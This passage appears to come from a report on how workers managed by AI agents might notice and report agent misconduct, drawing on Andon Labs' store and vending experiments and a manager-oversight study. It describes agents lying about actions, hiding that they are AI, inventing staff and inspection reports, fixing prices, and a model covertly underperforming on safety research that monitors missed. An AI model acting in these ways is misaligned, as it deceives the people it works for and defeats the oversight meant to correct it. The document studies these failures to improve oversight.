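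Even an obvious sign of misaligned behaviour may not settle whether anything is wrong. Luna paid Johnson $24 an hour and the shop's other two workers, both women, $22. When a New York Times reporter asked why, Luna answered that Johnson had more experience (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, The Star, 2026). This may well be true, because he had worked in retail for a long time and was the store lead. The women could learn about the gap by comparing wages, but they would need to know everyone's previous jobs and current duties to judge Luna's reason.

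| What the agent did | Who noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Luna said it had ordered tea | Luna, in a later email | The shop sells no tea |
| Luna said it had signed the lease | An Andon Labs employee | She knew a human had signed |
| Luna did not volunteer to applicants or a painter that it was an AI | The painter, some applicants and Andon Labs | Luna kept its camera off in interviews and admitted it when asked |
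| Luna tightened the phone rules after seeing an employee on camera | Andon Labs | Presumably its access to Luna's activity |
| HurumoAI's agents reported invented progress | Ratliff | The work did not exist |
| A vending agent invented a purchasing tool | Andon Labs' co-founder | He knew what tools it had |
| Models in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers and fixed prices | Andon Labs | Their emails and written reasoning |
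| Mona ordered eggs for a café without a stove | The baristas | They knew the kitchen |

The applicants, the painter and the baristas noticed things that reached them directly. When finding a problem required reading an agent's messages or reasoning, the deployer found it, because nobody else had access. These cases therefore do not show that workers would have missed those problems if they had had the same access. They also exclude any problems that nobody noticed, which may be more worrying.

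### Reporting it, and to whom

People who recognise a problem sometimes benefit from it. Another of Andon Labs' vending agents announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck. When the agent was about to give a different customer $1,000 of store credit for $1,000, he asked it to redo the calculation and got $50,000. After someone else asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent wrote to the lab for guidance, reporting costs of about $493,000 against revenue of $40, and eventually cancelled orders.

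One of these people exploited the mistake, and another person asked a question that led to its correction. The customers were hardly typical, since they worked at technology companies and often tried to trick the agents for fun, which Andon Labs welcomed as free testing. But employees can also have a motive to exploit an agent's mistakes, and few people would complain about a boss as lenient as Luna. In the published accounts, Andon Labs, not a colleague, raised the dismissed worker's lateness. Disclosure to workers is therefore more likely to expose an agent that treats them badly than one that is too generous to them.

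Other people keep quiet because they are afraid. The painter whom Luna hired for the shop's mural did not know at first that the client was an AI, and told NBC News that the job "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted it. The painter asked to remain anonymous for fear that Luna might retaliate or attack them personally, though Luna isn't known to have done either. A shop assistant whose hours next week depend on the agent has more to lose than a painter hired for a single job.

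An agent can punish someone for complaining without any intent to retaliate. Suppose Dana tells her agent three times that it has recorded her hours wrongly, and the agent saves a note that she "often disputes the schedule". Months later it may take the note as a sign that she is difficult to work with and offer extra shifts to somebody else. Dana could not tell this from bad luck unless she read the note. Disclosing it would help protect her when she reports problems, as well as help her find problems to report.

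The Platform Work Directive and California's SB 947 forbid employers to punish people for using the rights those laws grant. But a worker who tells the owner that the agent is inventing quotes would probably have to rely on more general whistleblower laws, because she isn't asking for her own data or contesting her own dismissal.

It also matters who receives the report. Staff at Andon Market talk to Luna on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the easiest way to raise a problem is to tell Luna. This is sensible when the agent has made an honest mistake. Andon Labs says that most of its agents' false statements were unintentional, and that the agents apologised and corrected themselves when someone pointed out the errors. But reporting to the agent works badly when it is misbehaving, as the invented Amazon script showed. Workers then need to reach a human through a channel that the agent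 cannot read or summarise.

The baristas in Stockholm put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. One barista told Euronews (2026) that he had made the display "especially for her as a present", but it also showed both the owner and the public what was going wrong. Andon Labs wants people to see its agents fail, whereas the owner of an ordinary café might have taken the display down.

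Journalists can also pass on reports. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records Luna's conduct as an AI incident, based on press articles. Most workers cannot count on this, because few shops attract coverage from outlets such as NBC News.

### Whether the deployer acts

Petersson said that Luna was much more reliable in writing than by voice. Andon Labs responded to the false statement about tea, or at least to this weakness, by switching entirely from voice to text.

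The lab's response to Luna's silence towards applicants is less clear. Luna interviewed about 20 people with its camera off, and one of them was confused about why it would not show its face. The lab asked Luna to explain the silence and published its answer, but the press reports do not mention any change to the practice. Petersson said the phone rule felt "dystopian", but NBC News does not mention its withdrawal.

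The lab held back because, according to Ynet's report of Petersson's comments, its oversight was meant to let the system show what it could do rather than steer it. Most deployers have no such research to protect, but some will have worse reasons for holding back. For example, an owner whose agent gets lower prices from suppliers by inventing rival offers may prefer not to know how it does so.

A deployer that learns of unauthorised conduct and lets it continue has more or less authorised it. A worker's report is therefore useful even when nothing changes, because the deployer can no longer say it didn't know. The worker needs a copy of the report, preferably stored where the agent cannot delete it.

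### What managers and monitors miss

If managers and automated monitors caught nearly everything, a deployer would need little help from its workers. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how carefully managers check an AI system's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said that their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to check the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

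Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference. It did matter to managers whose organisations already had agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on their charts | Told it was an AI tool | Effect of calling it an AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | Down 0.07 (16%) |
| Asked for an extra review | 50% | Up 22 percentage points |
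| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | Down 9 percentage points |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | Up 8 percentage points |

The accuracy measure also falls when managers flag things that were not errors. This may be why the published summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), gives a different figure of 18% fewer errors found. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, quotes a manager whose organisation has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

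These results deserve some caution. If 23% of participants had agents on their charts, the subgroup was only about 190 people split between three labels, and an effect found in one subgroup but not overall is more likely to be a fluke. Wiles and colleagues did check whether firm size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, and none did. The documents were job descriptions and budgets, so the experiment didn't test decisions about dismissal.

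Even so, accuracy of 0.44 is poor even before the label is changed. When an extra review was free, 98% of managers who were told that an AI tool had written the documents asked for one. A worker is an obvious second reader for a decision about her, and she is unlikely to skim it.

Software that monitors agents has different weaknesses. In 2025 Andon Labs had other AI models look for misconduct in its vending agents' activity. To save money, the lab gave each model only a short stretch of messages at a time, and it conceded that the models often could not determine whether an agent was telling the truth. It also had a model read the full history later, in larger pieces. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed one of its models covertly doing worse work on some safety research.

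Workers can help check an AI agent's statements without being better at it than monitors, provided they see the parts they can check. A monitor can read thousands of messages overnight, which no shop assistant will do, but it may lack the information to tell whether the shop sells tea, which the assistant knows. Luna's staff could check its claims about the stock, the staff and the day's events, but not its reasoning about suppliers in another state.

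### When the agent answers the questions

Many deployers will let the agent itself explain its decisions, because that is cheap and the agent is always available. In 2025 Petersson asked a vending agent who on its team made sure that prices were fair to everyone. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It described a pricing lead, a procurement specialist, a compliance officer and a business analyst, none of whom existed, and said that at least two of them reviewed every price change. When Petersson asked for their names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, then made up four and sent them to him.

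A worker who asks whether a human reviewed her dismissal could get the same kind of answer. That would be worse than no answer, because she might drop a complaint she would otherwise have made. Disclosure would then make misaligned behaviour less likely to be noticed, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Newer and larger models may invent less, but a deployer can avoid the problem entirely by getting the reviewers' names from a person or from a record the agent cannot edit.

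The same model also invented a safety inspection report when Petersson asked for the latest one. It gave him a link, a list of findings and the date of the next inspection, and said it had emailed him a copy. This was easier to catch, since he only had to open the link or check his inbox. A suspicious worker can test an answer that points to something outside the conversation.

A cleverer agent could adapt to whatever people can see. Fable 5 lied and fixed prices, but it would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The lab speculates that the model's limits depend less on how harmful an action is than on how easily someone could detect it. If so, letting staff read an agent's emails might only move the misconduct to phone calls.

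But the same speculation supports disclosure. An agent that avoids misconduct people can detect will avoid more of it if they can detect more, so disclosure might prevent some misconduct without anybody having to report it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much stays hidden. If an agent uses five channels and people can see only one, it can move its misconduct to the other four, but it has much less room to do so if they can see all five.

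Disclosure can also undermine a deployer's own checks on its agents. Andon Labs gave its vending agents a place for private notes, told them that nobody else could read these, and then read them. A staff handbook that gave workers the right to inspect an agent's memory would contradict that assurance if the agent read it. The lab might learn more by keeping some notes to itself than it would gain by showing them to staff. That is a fair argument for withholding a few monitoring tools, but not for withholding the notes an agent keeps about the workers themselves.

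### Evidence from the gig cases, and a missing experiment

The studies of Uber's and Shipt's pay are the best evidence that workers' records can reveal something hidden, but they revealed the effects of company policy, not software acting against its owner's instructions. Deliveroo's booking rules also worked as Deliveroo had designed them to. These cases therefore don't prove that disclosure catches misaligned agents.

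The gig cases are still relevant to part of the claim. A pay cut looks the same on a worker's payslip whether an executive ordered it or an agent came up with it, and she needs the same records to recognise it. But the company may respond differently when she reports it. Shipt had good reason to defend a formula it had chosen, whereas a company whose agent was underpaying people without permission might be glad to know, especially if it could be sued. Deployers may therefore respond better to reports of misaligned behaviour than the gig cases suggest. Workers may also be less persistent, because the gig workers were losing money and many kinds of misconduct cost the staff nothing.

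No controlled experiment appears to have varied how much information managed people get about an AI agent's decisions and then counted how often they caught it misbehaving. Wiles and colleagues tested managers, and the experiments on explanations mostly tested people making decisions with an AI system's help.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could hire people for a day's work under an agent they had secretly told to take a few minutes off some timesheets. Half the workers would receive only a notice that an AI agent was managing them, and the other half would also get the decision record. Afterwards, the researchers would explain what they had done and pay everyone in full.

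In the invented example, opening the record raised the chance of a visible trace from 0.5 to 0.8. The share of workers who report the problem would then rise from 6% to 9.6%. Detecting that difference would take about 870 people in each group, by the formula used for the cafés' premium shifts. If the researchers also asked workers at the end of the day whether they had noticed anything, the shares answering yes would be 20% and 32%, and detecting this larger difference would take only about 210 people per group. The researchers could then measure separately how many people noticed the problem but didn't report it.

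It is harder to study whether the deployer acts on reports this way, because the researchers would be the deployer. A company with many branches could test this by planting the same fault in each branch and recording how long local managers took to deal with the reports. In either design, some workers should have an agent that behaves properly, because otherwise a group that complained about everything would seem the best at noticing misconduct.
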